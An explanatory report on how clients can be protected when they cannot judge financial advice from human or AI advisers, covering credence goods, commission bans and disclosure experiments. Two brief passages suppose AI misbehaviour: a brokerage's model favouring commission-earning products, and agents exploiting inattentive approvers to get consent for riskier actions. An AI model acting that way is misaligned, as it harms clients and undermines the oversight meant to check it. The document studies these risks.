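# Protecting People Who Cannot Evaluate the Advice of AI Financial Agents

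## Why clients often cannot check financial advice

Financial advice is guidance on how to save, invest, borrow or insure. The person an adviser is supposed to act for is called the client, or in economics the principal. For most of the trade's history, advisers were human. Since around 2010, clients have also been able to use robo-advisers, regulated online services that use fixed rules to turn a short questionnaire into a managed portfolio. Many people now ask language models, AI systems trained on text that answer in ordinary language. They mostly use general-purpose chatbots such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini, which were not built or licensed for financial advice. Around half of the respondents to the survey in *AI Financial Advice* (2026) reported using language models in this way. An AI financial agent is any AI system that recommends financial decisions or carries them out for a client.

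A 45-year-old saver changes jobs and leaves a £100,000 pension pot with her former employer. She asks a chatbot where to put the money, and it recommends moving the whole pot into a particular fund until she is 65. She is the client, and the chatbot is acting as her adviser. *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (Feng, McDonald and Zhang, 2025) defines an agent more strictly, as software that contains one or more AI models and takes actions in an environment. The chatbot would meet this definition if it could also log in to the pension provider's website and place the order.

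The recommendation may be excellent, but she has no practical way to find out now, and probably won't have one in twenty years. Legislators, regulators and firms have tried to protect people in her position with disclosure, suitability rules, default options, outside reviewers and legal duties on the adviser. How well any of these can work depends on how much the client can check for herself, which with a pension is less than it first appears.

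### Credence goods

*The Economics of Credence Goods* (Dulleck, Kerschbamer and Sutter, 2011) describes three types of goods, using a classification that goes back to the economist Phillip Nelson. Buyers already know the quality of ordinary goods, such as petrol. They can judge search goods, such as clothes, by looking at them before purchase, but can judge experience goods, such as wine, only by consuming them. *Free Competition and the Optimal Amount of Fraud* (Darby and Karni, 1973) added the credence good, a service whose quality the buyer cannot judge even after receiving it, with the repair shop as the typical example.

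Dulleck and Kerschbamer (2006), in *On Doctors, Mechanics, and Computer Specialists*, describe what can go wrong when customers cannot judge an expert's work. A mechanic may do too little to fix the fault, replace an engine that only needed adjusting, or adjust the engine and bill for a new one. The owner notices the first problem because the car still does not run, but misses the other two because the car runs perfectly. Customers who can judge the work seem to get less of it. A Swiss study cited in the paper found that the average person was a third more likely to undergo one of seven major operations than a physician or a physician's relative.

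Judging a pension fund is harder than judging a car, because a car owner can see whether the car starts, while a saver whose fund grew by 4% last year cannot see whether it has worked or failed.

In Dulleck and Kerschbamer's model, markets can keep experts honest without outside help if three conditions hold. Customers must be alike. Diagnosis and treatment must go together, so that a customer who accepts the diagnosis is committed to the treatment. Finally, either the customer can verify which treatment she got, or the law makes the expert liable for a cheap treatment that fails. A pension saver can verify the treatment because her statement lists the fund, but her situation doesn't fit the other conditions well. Savers differ in age, debts, health and tolerance for risk, and a chatbot can recommend a fund that another company sells. Liability for a failed treatment is of little use while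 nobody can tell whether the treatment has failed. *From Digital Distrust to Codified Honesty* (2025) treats language models that supply financial, medical or legal expertise as sellers in markets of this kind.

Evidence from human advice suggests that clients do not notice when advice is poor. In 2012 ASIC, the Australian Securities and Investments Commission, published a review of 64 pieces of retirement advice that real clients had sought from advisers of their own choosing. Using benchmarks drawn up with an expert panel, its analysts graded 39% of the advice poor, 58% adequate and two pieces good. According to InvestSMART, an Australian investment website, 86% of the clients rated the advice as good quality, 81% trusted it "a lot" and only 5% rated it poor. On those figures, at least 22 of the roughly 25 clients who received poor advice did not recognise it as poor. The sample is small,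 and clients may give high marks for courtesy and clarity, which are real merits that chatbots also have in abundance. *How People Evaluate AI-, Expert-, and Peer-Style Financial Advice* (2026) reports an experiment in which adding an "Expert" label to AI-style advice was enough to raise its ratings.

### Late and noisy results

A saver who cannot judge advice when she gets it might hope to judge it later by what happens to her money, but she would need to know how large a loss to look for. The US Council of Economic Advisers' *The Effects of Conflicted Investment Advice on Retirement Savings* (2015) estimates from existing research that savers whose advisers profit from particular choices earn about 1 percentage point a year less, for example 5% instead of 6%. Over twenty years, £100,000 would then grow to about £265,000 instead of £321,000. Economists at the consultancy NERA challenged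 the report, as Panis recounts in *Comments on a Review of a White House Report* (2015), and the Council also calculated the national cost using a more cautious half a point. One point is a reasonable loss to test for, and large enough to matter a good deal in retirement.

Suppose, then, that bad advice costs the saver 1 point a year on average against a fair benchmark, meaning a low-cost portfolio with a similar level of risk. In any single year the gap may be nothing like 1 point, because her fund and the benchmark hold different things. Let the yearly gap have a standard deviation of 5 points, so that in about two years out of three it lies somewhere between 6 points behind and 4 points ahead. Averaging over n years shrinks the noise, and the standard error of the average gap is 5/√n. By the usual convention a loss counts as more than chance once it stands two standard errors from zero.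 That requires 1 = 2 × 5/√n, and so

n = (2 × 5 / 1)² = 100 years.

After ten years the standard error is still 1.6 points, which is more than the loss itself. If the yearly gaps follow a bell curve and are independent of each other, about one in four badly advised savers will be ahead of the benchmark and have reason to be pleased with their advisers. After thirty years, about one in seven still will be. The full century gives a saver only a 50% chance of passing the test, because the measured gap is as likely to fall below the true gap as above it. For an 80% chance, she would need about 200 years. Checking the account every month does not help, because the precision of the average depends on the length of the record, not on how often she measures.

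The time needed to detect a loss depends heavily on its size and on how closely the benchmark follows her fund. A loss of half a point takes 400 years to detect, while a loss of 3 points takes 11. If the benchmark follows her fund so closely that the standard deviation is 2 points, the 1-point loss can be detected after 16 years. So a client can detect large losses, and smaller ones where there is an obvious benchmark. But she has to know which benchmark to use, and someone who knows that may not have needed the advice.

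When advice leaves out only a charge, a saver can check it more easily, because comparing two funds' annual fees takes minutes and requires no statistics. She must still know that the fee matters and where to find it, and the Council of Economic Advisers cites research in which households were confused about what they paid. A fund with a low fee may also still be wrong for her.

A saver also cannot compare the pension she chose with the one she gave up, because she lives through only one of them. When the British Steel Pension Scheme was restructured in 2017, about 7,700 members took advice and transferred out, giving up a guaranteed income for a pot of investments. Britain's Financial Conduct Authority later reviewed the cases, and its *British Steel Pension Scheme transfers* (2024) estimates that 46% of the advice was unsuitable. Many members had not complained, partly because they did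 not know whether their advice was bad. One told the regulator, "I am not sure if I had bad advice or not."

To find out whether a member had lost money, firms calculated how large a pot would be needed, at current prices, to buy an annuity (a guaranteed income for life) that matched the pension the member had given up. They then compared that sum with the member's actual pot. The result depended heavily on when they did this. In an independent expert's review before the redress scheme, 47 of the 166 people with unsuitable advice (28%) were no worse off. Under the redress scheme, the share was 70.1%. The two groups had different advisers, but the FCA links the rise to economic conditions, above all a fall in the cost of annuities. However, the Financial Regulators Complaints Commissioner's *Summary of the Final Report* concludes that the steelworkers are still not where they would have been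 had they stayed in their pension scheme.

### Four ways advice can fail

A disappointing balance also says nothing about its cause, and the cause decides which protection could have helped.

The adviser may have a conflict of interest, meaning it gains if the client chooses one option over another. A fund may pay an adviser every year for the money that clients keep in it, or an employer may reward the adviser for hitting a sales target. In 78% of the Australian cases, the adviser's pay came from product commissions or a percentage of the client's assets. A company that runs AI advice software may also collect commissions. *AI and Financial Agents with MIT CSAIL Professor Andrew W. Lo* (Woods, 2026) reports the finance professor's warning that a brokerage could instruct its model to favour the products that earn it commissions. The model's answer would read just as fluently to the saver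 with or without that instruction.

An adviser with nothing to gain may still be mistaken. Lo complains that language models deliver good and bad advice in the same convincing tone, so the client hears none of the hesitation that might have warned her. How often the models err is less clear. Professional Adviser's *AI models give inaccurate financial advice 57% of the time* (2026) takes its headline figure from the financial technology firm Saturn, and a vendor's test is weak evidence of the true rate. More encouragingly, *AI Financial Advice* finds that the models' advice broadly agrees, with some departures, with life cycle theory, the economists' account of how people should spread saving and spending over their lives. Both findings could be true, since a model can be right about the value of diversifying and wrong about a tax allowance. Lo is fairly relaxed about general questions but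 tells people to be very careful with calculations about their own circumstances.

Advice can also be honest and generally correct but unsuitable for the client. An all-share fund may suit a 45-year-old with a secure job but not one who must clear a large debt in three years. Advisers in the Australian review often investigated the client's circumstances poorly, and some left debts out of the advice. About 44% of the written advice did not consider how long the client's money would last. Suitability rules address this failure by requiring a recommendation to match the client's goals, finances, and willingness and ability to bear risk. A chatbot's advice depends a good deal on what the client thinks to mention. *AI Financial Advice* finds that the content of the answers depends on both the model and what users ask, and varies with the user's gender and financial literacy.

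Last, the agent may give sound advice but place the wrong order. It might put the money into a fund with a similar name, leave half of it in cash, or sell twice. This is the easiest failure to catch because a statement shows what the client owns, but she has to read the statement and get it from the pension provider rather than from the agent that made the error.

A single recommendation can have several of these problems at once, and fixing one may not fix the others. Ending commissions does not prevent honest errors, and making a model more accurate can also make it better at serving its owner's interests.

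### What the client would have to check in each role

How much falls to the client also depends on how much of the work she has handed over. *The Mills Review* (Mills, 2026), a study of AI in retail finance for the FCA, describes five roles for the human, adapted from Feng and colleagues. They apply to the pension pot as follows.

| Client's role | Who does what | What the client would have to check |
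|---|---|---|
| Operator | The AI explains a fund's terms when asked; the client chooses and places the order | Whether each explanation is accurate and leaves out nothing important |
| Collaborator | Client and AI compare funds together, and she can edit the result | Whether the comparison includes the right funds and the right figures |
| Consultant | The AI draws up a transfer plan and asks for her preferences | Whether the plan as a whole suits her, and whether the AI asked the right questions |
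| Approver | The AI prepares the transfer; she signs off the key steps | Whether this transfer is right, and whether the AI refers every step that matters to her |
| Observer | The AI moves money within limits she set earlier; she monitors the outcome | Whether the limits were wise, whether the record is complete, and when to stop the agent |

The word "consultant" can be confusing because it refers to the client, whom the AI consults while leading the work. Feng and colleagues' original description and the Mills Review's fuller account both have the AI in the lead, but the review's executive summary describes nearly the opposite, with the AI recommending and the human deciding.

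In Feng and colleagues' scheme, a user who acts as an operator can check each statement in an explanation against the fund's documents. A collaborator can still take over the agent's work at any time. A consultant may only be able to pause the agent and ask for changes. She receives the plan as a whole, and it may be weak because nobody asked her a question that mattered.

When the user is only an approver, her check on the agent is reduced to signing off on its actions. Feng and colleagues worry that inattentive users may rubber-stamp these actions, and that agents might exploit this to get consent for riskier ones. They also point out that the agent has to recognise which actions are consequential enough to need approval. If the pension saver could not judge the recommendation in conversation, she will be no better able to judge it when asked to approve it.

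In Feng and colleagues' version, the observer has only activity logs and an emergency off-switch. In Mills's version, she also sets the boundaries in advance. She can find a botched order in the logs, but she can detect the other failures only by watching results, which takes a hundred years.

A serious argument for letting the agent act alone is that a client who cannot follow complex information may introduce errors the agent would have avoided, as Feng and colleagues acknowledge. Savers, for example, sometimes overrule a sound plan during a market fall. In the Mills Review's survey, one in five UK adults said they would use an AI that acts by itself within preset goals. But the argument holds only if someone has established that the agent does better without the client, and she is not in a position to do that. Feng and colleagues also treat autonomy as a design decision separate from capability,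 so the company that builds the agent can make even a very capable one ask before it moves her pension.

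## Undercover clients, adviser mistakes and bans on commission

People often blame poor financial advice on commission, a payment that the adviser receives from the company whose product the client buys. Several governments have banned it in response. A ban makes sense if advisers knowingly sell poor products for the money. But some advisers may sincerely believe in those products and would keep recommending them without commission. Researchers have tried to distinguish the two kinds of adviser by looking at what advisers tell strangers and what they buy for themselves.

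### What advisers told undercover clients

Mullainathan, Noeth and Schoar (2012), in *The Market for Financial Advice*, sent trained auditors, posing as ordinary clients, to financial advisers. Each auditor brought a portfolio whose strengths or faults the researchers already knew, so they didn't have to wait decades for the returns to tell whether the advice would improve it.

Some auditors presented a returns-chasing portfolio, which holds whatever has recently gone up. This mistake benefits the adviser, because a client who chases returns keeps buying new funds. Other auditors held a large amount of stock in the company they worked for, so its bankruptcy could take both their wages and their savings. A third group already had a good portfolio of index funds, which hold all the shares in a market at low cost instead of paying a manager to pick some. The researchers classed both the company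 stock and the index funds as against the adviser's interests, because an adviser earns little from a client who keeps them.

An adviser acting purely for the client would have corrected the returns-chasing and the holdings of company stock and left the index funds alone. The advisers behaved more like people thinking only of their own income. They failed to correct their clients' mistakes and often reinforced those that earned them money. They encouraged returns-chasing and pushed actively managed funds with higher fees, even when the client already had a well-diversified, low-fee portfolio and would have been better off without the advice.

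The auditors could record what the advisers recommended but not why. An adviser who believed that a skilled manager beats the index would also have told the client to sell her index funds. An audit of a chatbot would have the same limit, though it would be much cheaper, since investigators could present one portfolio thousands of times and change a single detail each time.

### What advisers bought for themselves

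If advisers know that the funds they sell are poor, they should avoid them when investing their own money. Estate agents seem to make a similar distinction, since Levitt and Syverson found that they leave their own homes on the market for longer than their clients' homes and sell them at higher prices. *The Misguided Beliefs of Financial Advisors* (Linnainmaa, Melzer and Previtero, 2018; published in the *Journal of Finance* in 2021) cites this research and looks for a similar gap between financial advisers' own investments and their clients'.

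The data covered 488,263 clients and 3,276 advisers with their own accounts at two Canadian firms from 1999 to 2013. The advisers earned commission, had no legal duty to put clients first, and could recommend any company's mutual funds. Their own portfolios were much like their clients', and usually a little worse where they differed.

| | Clients | Advisers |
|---|---|---|
| Average yearly charge of the funds | 2.36% | 2.43% |
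| Share of money in index and other passive funds | 1.5% | 1.2% |
| Average rank of funds bought, by the previous year's return (100 = best) | 60 | 63 |
| Yearly turnover in ordinary, non-retirement accounts | 34% | 52% |
| Yearly return compared with a passive benchmark, after fees and commission | about −3.2 points | about −3.0 points |

In the last row, advisers' returns include the commission they earned on their own purchases. Even so, they trailed the benchmark by about 3 points a year, and the small difference between their returns and their clients' could easily be due to chance.

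Linnainmaa and colleagues found several pieces of evidence against the idea that advisers bought these funds for show, to persuade clients to do the same. Clients could see an adviser's portfolio only if the adviser chose to reveal it. Advisers with more of their own money at stake, for whom a show would have been costly, invested more like their clients. The average adviser would also have earned 0.75 percentage points a year more by copying the clients' portfolios, so the worst choices were often ones that no client shared. More than 400 advisers left the business during the study, and most kept their portfolios at the firm. They no longer had clients to persuade, but they went on chasing returns and buying funds that were just as expensive for their type as before.

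The advisers don't seem to have learned these habits on the job. Some had been clients of the firms before they started work there, and they chased returns slightly more then than they did later.

These beliefs cost clients money. When an adviser died, retired or left, the firm usually passed the whole client list to a colleague, so the researchers could compare the same clients under two advisers. About 1% of a client's purchases coincided with one by the future adviser before the change, and that share more than quadrupled afterwards. Clients of the tenth of advisers whose own investments performed best earned about 1.6 percentage points a year more than clients of the tenth whose investments performed worst. That gap is larger than the 1 percentage point that the Council of Economic Advisers attributed to conflicts of interest.

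Advisers who themselves held expensive, poorly diversified funds had, if anything, more clients than their peers. Under the assumptions used earlier for the pension saver, a client would need about 39 years to detect a shortfall of 1.6 points a year. Most of the advisers rated their financial knowledge as high, but they continued to hold portfolios that trailed by nearly twice as much.

A ban on commission gives these advisers no reason to change. It is meant to align advisers' interests with their clients', but these advisers already treat a client's money as they treat their own. Linnainmaa and colleagues suggest better education, or screening through professional licences. They also note that a regulator would have to define good advice, and might limit clients' choices or raise the price of advice by keeping people out of the trade.

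This doesn't show that commission is harmless. An average can hide a minority of advisers who put their own pay first, and *Costly Financial Advice*, an earlier draft by Linnainmaa, Melzer and Previtero (2015), reported that advisers sometimes made trades that benefited only themselves. Commission may also affect who becomes an adviser. Someone who sincerely believes in expensive funds can make a good living selling them, while someone who prefers index funds may struggle. Over the years, the profession could fill with people who believe in costly products, without anyone having lied to a client. The paper raises a similar concern about firms that hire such people, though the concern did not apply to its own sample, whose advisers ran their own franchises. If commission does select advisers in this way, a ban might improve advisers' beliefs after all, but only gradually, as new advisers replaced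 existing ones.

More recent evidence suggests that the habit is not limited to Canada. In a survey experiment by Baeckström and Matkovskyy (2025), professional advisers had a strong tendency to recommend portfolios like their own to the clients described to them, though older and more experienced advisers did so less. A language model has no savings, so investigators cannot inspect them to tell whether its bad advice comes from a mistake or from self-interest. They would have to look at the model's instructions and at how its owner makes money.

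### Free and unbiased advice

A German brokerage tried to remove both problems at once. In 2009 it offered free advice to about 8,000 randomly chosen customers, by email and then by telephone if they did not reply. The recommendations came from portfolio software that earned no commission and was designed only to spread the client's risk better. Forschung Frankfurt (2011), the research magazine of Goethe University, reports that the customers had trailed the market by about 6% a year after adjusting for risk. The average client who took the advice had 52% of the portfolio in German shares, and the software would have cut this to 31%.

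Bhattacharya, Hackethal and colleagues (2012) found in *Is Unbiased Financial Advice to Retail Investors Sufficient?* that about 5% of the customers accepted the offer. Those who accepted were more likely to be male, older, wealthier and financially sophisticated, and had been with the brokerage for longer. Customers with the worst past results, who could have gained the most, were less likely to accept.

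Most of those who accepted the offer of advice then ignored much of it. A slide by Hackethal and Inderst (2015) shows that 220 of about 400 participants acted on the advice, fewer than 3% of those offered it. On average, advised clients carried out less than a fifth of the recommendations, and nobody carried out all of them. More than a third went against the advice, for example by selling securities they had been told to keep, according to *Good Financial Advice* (Bhattacharya, Hackethal and colleagues, 2011).

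One possible reason is effort. Following the advice in full meant replacing about 75% of the portfolio, though these customers already turned over about 70% every year. The researchers also wondered whether the advice looked too similar to the other investment tips people receive, which seems to me the more worrying explanation. A client who cannot judge advice can't tell when it is unbiased. Honest advisers then gain little from being honest, and clients with good reason to distrust advisers in general turn down the ones who could help them.

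The trial's participants were active customers of a brokerage, many of them used to picking shares for themselves. Savers who seek out an adviser may listen more. The trial still shows that free, unbiased advice is not enough by itself, so a good AI adviser may not help the people who most need one just by being available.

How clients pay for advice may affect how often they follow it. *Switching from commissions on mutual funds to flat-fees* (Meyer, Uhr and colleagues, 2023) studied a German online bank that let clients swap commission for a flat fee of 0.7% to 1% of their portfolio a year. The bank then refunded any commission it received from fund companies. Its advisers earned the same salaries as before, were assigned client calls at random and recommended similar products under both schemes. Yet the 699 advised clients who switched became at least 38% more likely to follow a recommendation.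 Clients had been following about 15% of recommendations, so this is a rise to roughly 20%. Before the difference in fees, the switchers' risk-adjusted returns improved by 3.5 percentage points a year compared with those of similar clients who stayed on commission.

In a survey, the 45 respondents on the flat fee rated its advice as better than advice under commission, although the advice was the same. Removing a conflict can evidently make people trust an adviser more, and in this case the trust seems to have helped them. With Canada's sincere but mistaken advisers, the same increase in trust would have led clients to put more money into poor funds. Meyer and colleagues also warn against treating their results as a case for a ban. The clients who switched did so by choice, and were wealthier and better diversified to begin with. Nobody knows how many of the others would have given up advice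 if the flat fee had been compulsory.

### Britain after the ban

Britain banned commission from product companies to investment advisers at the end of 2012, as part of the Retail Distribution Review. Clients then had to agree a charge with the adviser and pay it themselves. The review also raised the minimum qualifications for advisers, which makes it harder to isolate the effect of the ban.

The clearest change was in what advisers sold. The FCA's *Post-implementation review of the Retail Distribution Review* (2014) reports that sales of products that had paid high commission fell, while sales of those that had paid little or none rose. Europe Economics, the consultancy that did the research, considered other causes, such as the growth of online investment platforms, but judged that they did not fully explain such a sudden change around the date of the ban. This counts against the idea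 that British advisers had recommended the products only because they believed in them, since sincere beliefs would not have changed so suddenly when the ban began. Better qualifications may have changed some minds, but probably more gradually, as advisers passed their exams. So the Canadian result does not hold everywhere, and commission had influenced at least some British advice.

The effect on cost is less clear, and in 2014 the FCA could not say whether the total cost of investing had gone up or down. Product charges fell by at least the amount of the old commission, and some may have fallen further as platforms and advisers bargained for cheaper versions. But the price of advice appears to have risen, at least for some clients. Suppose a fund used to charge 1.5% a year and passed 0.5% to the adviser. On £100,000, the ban saves the client £500 a year in fund charges. She pays the same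 as before if the adviser now bills her £500 a year, and is £250 worse off if the bill is £750.

It also could not conclude much about the quality of advice, though it expected improvement. The British Steel pension transfers, which came more than four years after the ban, suggest that bad advice continued.

A ban on commission leaves other incentives in place. Oxera's *How to pay for advice and distribution in financial services?* (2018) points out that any payment that depends on a sale gives the adviser a reason to recommend the sale, even if the client pays it. An adviser who earns a fee only if a pension transfer goes ahead will find it harder to advise the client against transferring. In 2020 the FCA banned such charges for most transfers out of guaranteed pensions. Similarly, a company that runs an AI agent could refuse all commission and still earn more each time the agent trades.

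### Whether poorer clients lose advice

The main objection to bans is that they take advice away from people with modest savings. Commission hides the price, which is unfair to clients but also makes them more willing to seek advice. In the Canadian data, the median client had C$23,500. On a common type of fund, the adviser received about 5% at the time of sale, or C$1,175 for an account of that size. The client saw no bill and instead paid through a yearly fund charge of around C$555. Many people who accept that arrangement would refuse to write a cheque for C$1,175. Meyer and colleagues likewise expect that households with below-median wealth may avoid advisers who charge a fixed or hourly fee.

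The first British evidence was fairly reassuring. In 2014 the FCA found little sign that advice had become much harder to get, although banks and some other advisers had left the market, mostly in the run-up to the ban. Most advisers said they could take on more clients. Some consumers saw the true price of advice for the first time and decided it was not worth paying, which may have been the right decision for those who had been getting poor advice.

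By 2020 the results were more mixed. The FCA's *Evaluation of the impact of the Retail Distribution Review* (2020) reports that 4.1 million adults had received financial advice in the previous year, up from 3.1 million in 2017. Investment Executive, a Canadian trade publication, reports about 4% more advisers than in 2012. These figures do not suggest a collapse, although the comparison of customer numbers starts in 2017 and so cannot show the ban's effect in 2013. But the average advised customer had more than £150,000 under advice. Among adults with at least £10,000 to invest, 54% had received no formal help with investment decisions in the past year, and 37% kept all of that money in cash.

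For these people, going without advice may cost more than bad advice would. In an FCA illustration, £10,000 left in cash from 2008 to 2018 grew to £11,720, while the same sum invested grew to £21,905. If a conflicted adviser had persuaded the saver to invest and cost her 1 percentage point a year, she would have ended with about £20,000. Even if she had lost 3 points a year, like the Canadian clients, she would have had about £16,500, well above the cash figure. Investors did well in that decade, and another decade might have reversed the result. The comparison also assumes that the adviser would have got her to invest. But it shows why someone who cares about poorer savers might prefer a biased adviser to none.

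I think the objection is serious but that its supporters often blame the ban for too much. The most common reason people gave the FCA for not seeking full advice was that they did not think they needed it. In Germany, 95% of customers turned down free advice. Price is only one reason people go without advice. Bringing back commission would therefore help mainly by paying people to go out and persuade customers, and those people would again have a reason to sell them the wrong product.

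Automated advice could in principle reach these savers at a price they would accept, but in 2020 only 1.3% of British adults had used such a service in the previous year. General-purpose chatbots have since become far more popular, and each extra conversation costs their owners very little. A ban on commission for AI advisers would therefore be less likely to shut out small savers than the same ban on human advisers, whose time is expensive. However, companies that offer free advice and are banned from taking commission will look for another source of income.

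### The Netherlands, Australia and the European Union

There is less evidence from other countries. The Netherlands banned commission on mortgages and complex products in 2013 and on investment services in 2014, and has kept the ban. Oxera (2015), comparing several countries' rules, thought it too early to judge the effects of such bans, and noted that the Dutch regulator planned to wait until 2017 for its own review. It also doubted that one rule would suit every market, because the problems differed between countries and products.

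Australia passed its ban in 2012, and the number of financial advisers there fell by more than a third between 2018 and 2023. The ban may have contributed to this fall, as opponents of bans can argue, but the timing suggests that it was not the main cause. The fall came several years after the ban took effect. In the meantime, Australia had introduced tougher education standards and an exam for advisers, and its big banks had largely left the business after a public inquiry into misconduct.

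The European Union already had a partial ban. Its MiFID II investment rules stop advisers who call themselves independent from keeping commission, but let other advisers take it. The ban relies on clients to notice the label and know what it means. In Britain, which had similar labels, the FCA found in 2014 that consumers had a limited understanding of both the charges and the difference between "independent" and "restricted" advice.

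Consumer groups wanted the EU to go further. *The case for banning commissions* (2019), by BEUC, the federation of European consumer organisations, argues that commission rewards advisers for selling products rather than for finding suitable ones. It cites undercover visits by regulators and BEUC members, in which the recommendations often did not fit the client's investment profile. The financial industry replied that small savers would lose access to advice under a ban, and several governments, including Germany's, agreed.

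The opponents of a ban won. In May 2023 the European Commission proposed to ban commission only on sales made without advice, which left out advised sales, BEUC's main concern. In 2024 the European Parliament and the member states each removed even this limited ban from their versions of the law and relied on further safeguards instead. In most of the EU, advisers can still take commission from fund companies if they tell the client about it and do not claim to be independent.

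## Experiments on disclosing an adviser's conflict of interest

Making advisers disclose a commission is much easier than banning it, because disclosure leaves products and pay as they are and lets the client decide what to make of the conflict. For disclosure to protect her, four things have to be true:

1. She notices the conflict.
2. She understands what it means for her.
3. She knows how far to discount the advice.
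4. She has somewhere else to go.

The argument also depends on the adviser giving the same advice as before. Researchers have tested each of these assumptions on human advisers, and most hold less often than the policy's popularity would suggest.

### What borrowers made of a broker's pay

In 2002 the US housing department proposed that mortgage brokers disclose what lenders paid them. Lenders paid brokers a premium when borrowers accepted an interest rate above the lender's standard one. On a $100,000 loan, an extra three-quarters of a percentage point brought a premium of about $2,500. Brokers could use this money to lower the borrower's upfront charges or keep it, and the department feared that many kept it.

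Lacko and Pappalardo (2004), in *The Effect of Mortgage Broker Compensation Disclosures on Consumers and Competition*, tested disclosure of mortgage brokers' compensation for the US Federal Trade Commission (FTC). They recruited 517 people in shopping malls who had recently taken out a mortgage or were looking for one. Each person compared the costs of two hypothetical loans, one from a broker and one from a direct lender, though the forms did not show which was which. Some people saw forms that disclosed the broker's premium, and others saw the same forms without that disclosure.

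About 90% of participants who did not see the disclosure correctly identified the cheaper loan, compared with 63% to 72% of those who saw it, depending on the wording. When the two loans cost the same, nearly everyone who did not see the disclosure recognized this, but only about half of those who saw it did, and most of those who got it wrong thought the broker's loan was more expensive.

The department's proposed form shows how this could happen. A broker might list charges of $4,000 and subtract a $2,500 payment from the lender, leaving the borrower to pay $1,500. A direct lender charging the same $1,500 and earning just as much would list only the $1,500, because the rule did not apply to direct lenders. A borrower who compared $4,000 with $1,500 would pick the wrong loan or think the costs differed when they were the same.

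Only 25% of the people who saw the disclosure could explain that it meant lower upfront costs in exchange for a higher interest rate. Even among those who could, only 55% got both cost comparisons right, compared with 88% of the people who never saw the disclosure. FTC staff wrote one of the three versions of the disclosure, and it did no better than the other two.

The test was somewhat biased against disclosure. The broker's loan was never the more expensive one, so suspicion of the broker could only mislead people. In a market where brokers kept the premium, some suspicion would have helped borrowers. But there was little room for improvement, since nine in ten could already identify the cheaper loan from the costs alone. Lacko and Pappalardo recommended making those costs clearer and telling borrowers that the broker may not be shopping on their behalf.

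The FTC's researchers had also removed other details from the forms so that people would see the disclosure. Outside experiments, many people never see one. Drug companies' payments to American doctors are public, but *The paradox of disclosure* (Sah, 2023) cites a study in which only 8% of participants managed to find their own doctor on a website that lists the payments.

### How far to discount the advice

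A client who has read and understood the disclosure still needs to know how much the conflict has distorted the advice. *The Dirt on Coming Clean* (Cain, Loewenstein and Moore, 2005) reports the best-known experiment on this question, in which people guessed how much money was in a jar of coins. Cain's doctoral dissertation, which has the same title, gives the full results.

The participants were 147 students at Carnegie Mellon University. Half were estimators, who saw each of six jars for about ten seconds from about three feet away. They earned $5 for a guess within 50 cents of the true value, less for a worse guess, and nothing for a guess more than $5 off. The others were advisers, who could examine the jars closely and knew that each held between $10 and $30. Each adviser wrote down a suggested value for an estimator.

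One group of advisers earned more when the estimator was accurate, and the other earned more when the estimator guessed too high, up to $5.50 for a guess more than $5 above the true value. Some estimators paired with advisers in the second group saw a note in large bold type under the suggestion explaining how the adviser was paid, while the rest were not told. All advisers also gave the researchers a private estimate, with a bonus for accuracy, which let the researchers compare what advisers believed with what they advised.

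| Average per jar | Adviser gains from accuracy | Adviser gains from a high guess, hidden | Adviser gains from a high guess, disclosed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adviser's private estimate | $15.62 | $16.79 | $16.95 |
| Adviser's suggestion | $16.48 | $20.16 | $24.16 |
| Estimator's guess | $14.21 | $16.81 | $18.14 |
| Size of estimator's error | $5.25 | $5.14 | $6.69 |
| Estimator's earnings | $1.64 | $1.59 | $1.25 |
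| Adviser's earnings | $1.69 | $1.50 | $1.86 |

Advisers whose conflict of interest was hidden suggested values about $3 above their private estimates. When the conflict was disclosed to estimators, advisers suggested values about $7 above their private estimates. Disclosure also made estimators more sceptical, and they guessed about $6 below the suggestion instead of about $3.35 below it. But this additional discount of roughly $2.70 did not offset the additional $4 in the advice. With disclosure, estimators made larger errors and earned less, while their advisers earned more.

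The result is a little weaker than its reputation, and the fall in estimators' earnings narrowly misses statistical significance. The jars held $18.16 on average, and the average guess when the conflict was disclosed was $18.14, although individual guesses were less accurate. People tended to underestimate the jars' value, so inflated advice sometimes moved their guesses closer to the truth.

The same researchers therefore ran a second experiment with 261 people and four real houses near the university, whose prices participants could judge better. Each estimator kept the same adviser for all four houses. Advisers with a hidden conflict suggested prices about $31,000 above their private estimates, and those with a disclosed conflict about $52,000 above. Disclosure led estimators to take about $14,000 more off the advice, but the advice was about $19,000 higher. With disclosure, estimators'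 earnings fell by more than a third, from $1.37 to $0.87 per house, and this time the drop was unlikely to be due to chance.

Cain suggests two reasons why advisers exaggerated more. They may have expected estimators to discount their advice and inflated it to compensate. They may also have felt less guilty about misleading someone who had been warned, which psychologists call moral licensing. *When Sunlight Fails to Disinfect* (Cain, Loewenstein and Moore, 2011) reports further experiments on both mechanisms.

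On the client's side, people find it hard to ignore a number once they have seen it. In another of Cain's experiments, 112 students guessed the population of the United States after seeing a figure that was 50% too high or 50% too low. Some learned that the figure came from a person trying to make them guess too high, or too low. Others saw a vague warning, like those financial firms print, that the person may have been trying to influence them one way or the other. The figures strongly affected the guesses, and none of the warnings made a detectable difference.

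Knowing how advisers behave on average would give clients only limited help. In the house experiment, the amount that advisers with a disclosed conflict added to their estimates varied widely, with a standard deviation of about $53,000, slightly more than the average. A client who subtracted exactly the average amount would still have been wrong by tens of thousands of dollars with many advisers.

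Disclosure has worked well in some laboratory experiments, but Cain and Banker (2020), in *Do Conflict of Interest Disclosures Facilitate Public Trust?*, argue that these experiments often make it unrealistically clear that the adviser is lying on purpose. A client can disregard advice she knows is a lie. She will find it harder to discount advice from advisers like those in the Canadian data, who bought the same expensive funds for themselves. If the disclosure makes her ask whether her adviser is a liar, she may correctly decide that the adviser is honest and then follow the bad advice.

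### Clients who distrust the advice and follow it anyway

A client might also recognize bad advice and still find it awkward to refuse. In *The Burden of Disclosure* (2013), Sah, Loewenstein and Cain gave people an easy choice of which of two dice to roll for prizes such as gift cards and chocolate bars. Die A had the better prizes, and 98% of people in a trial run preferred it. A stranger acting as adviser recommended one of the dice and watched the person choose. Some advisers got a roll of their own only if the person chose die B.

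Most of these advisers recommended die B. When they did not disclose the conflict, 53% of the choosers who received this advice followed it. When they disclosed it, 81% did. Choosers who were told about the conflict trusted their advisers less than those who were not, but felt more uncomfortable about turning them down. Sah and colleagues compare the disclosure to a request from a beggar, because once the chooser knows what the adviser stands to gain, refusing means denying the adviser that gain. The gap was larger in a second experiment with better prizes, including a $50 voucher, where 36% followed the advice without disclosure and 82% followed it with disclosure.

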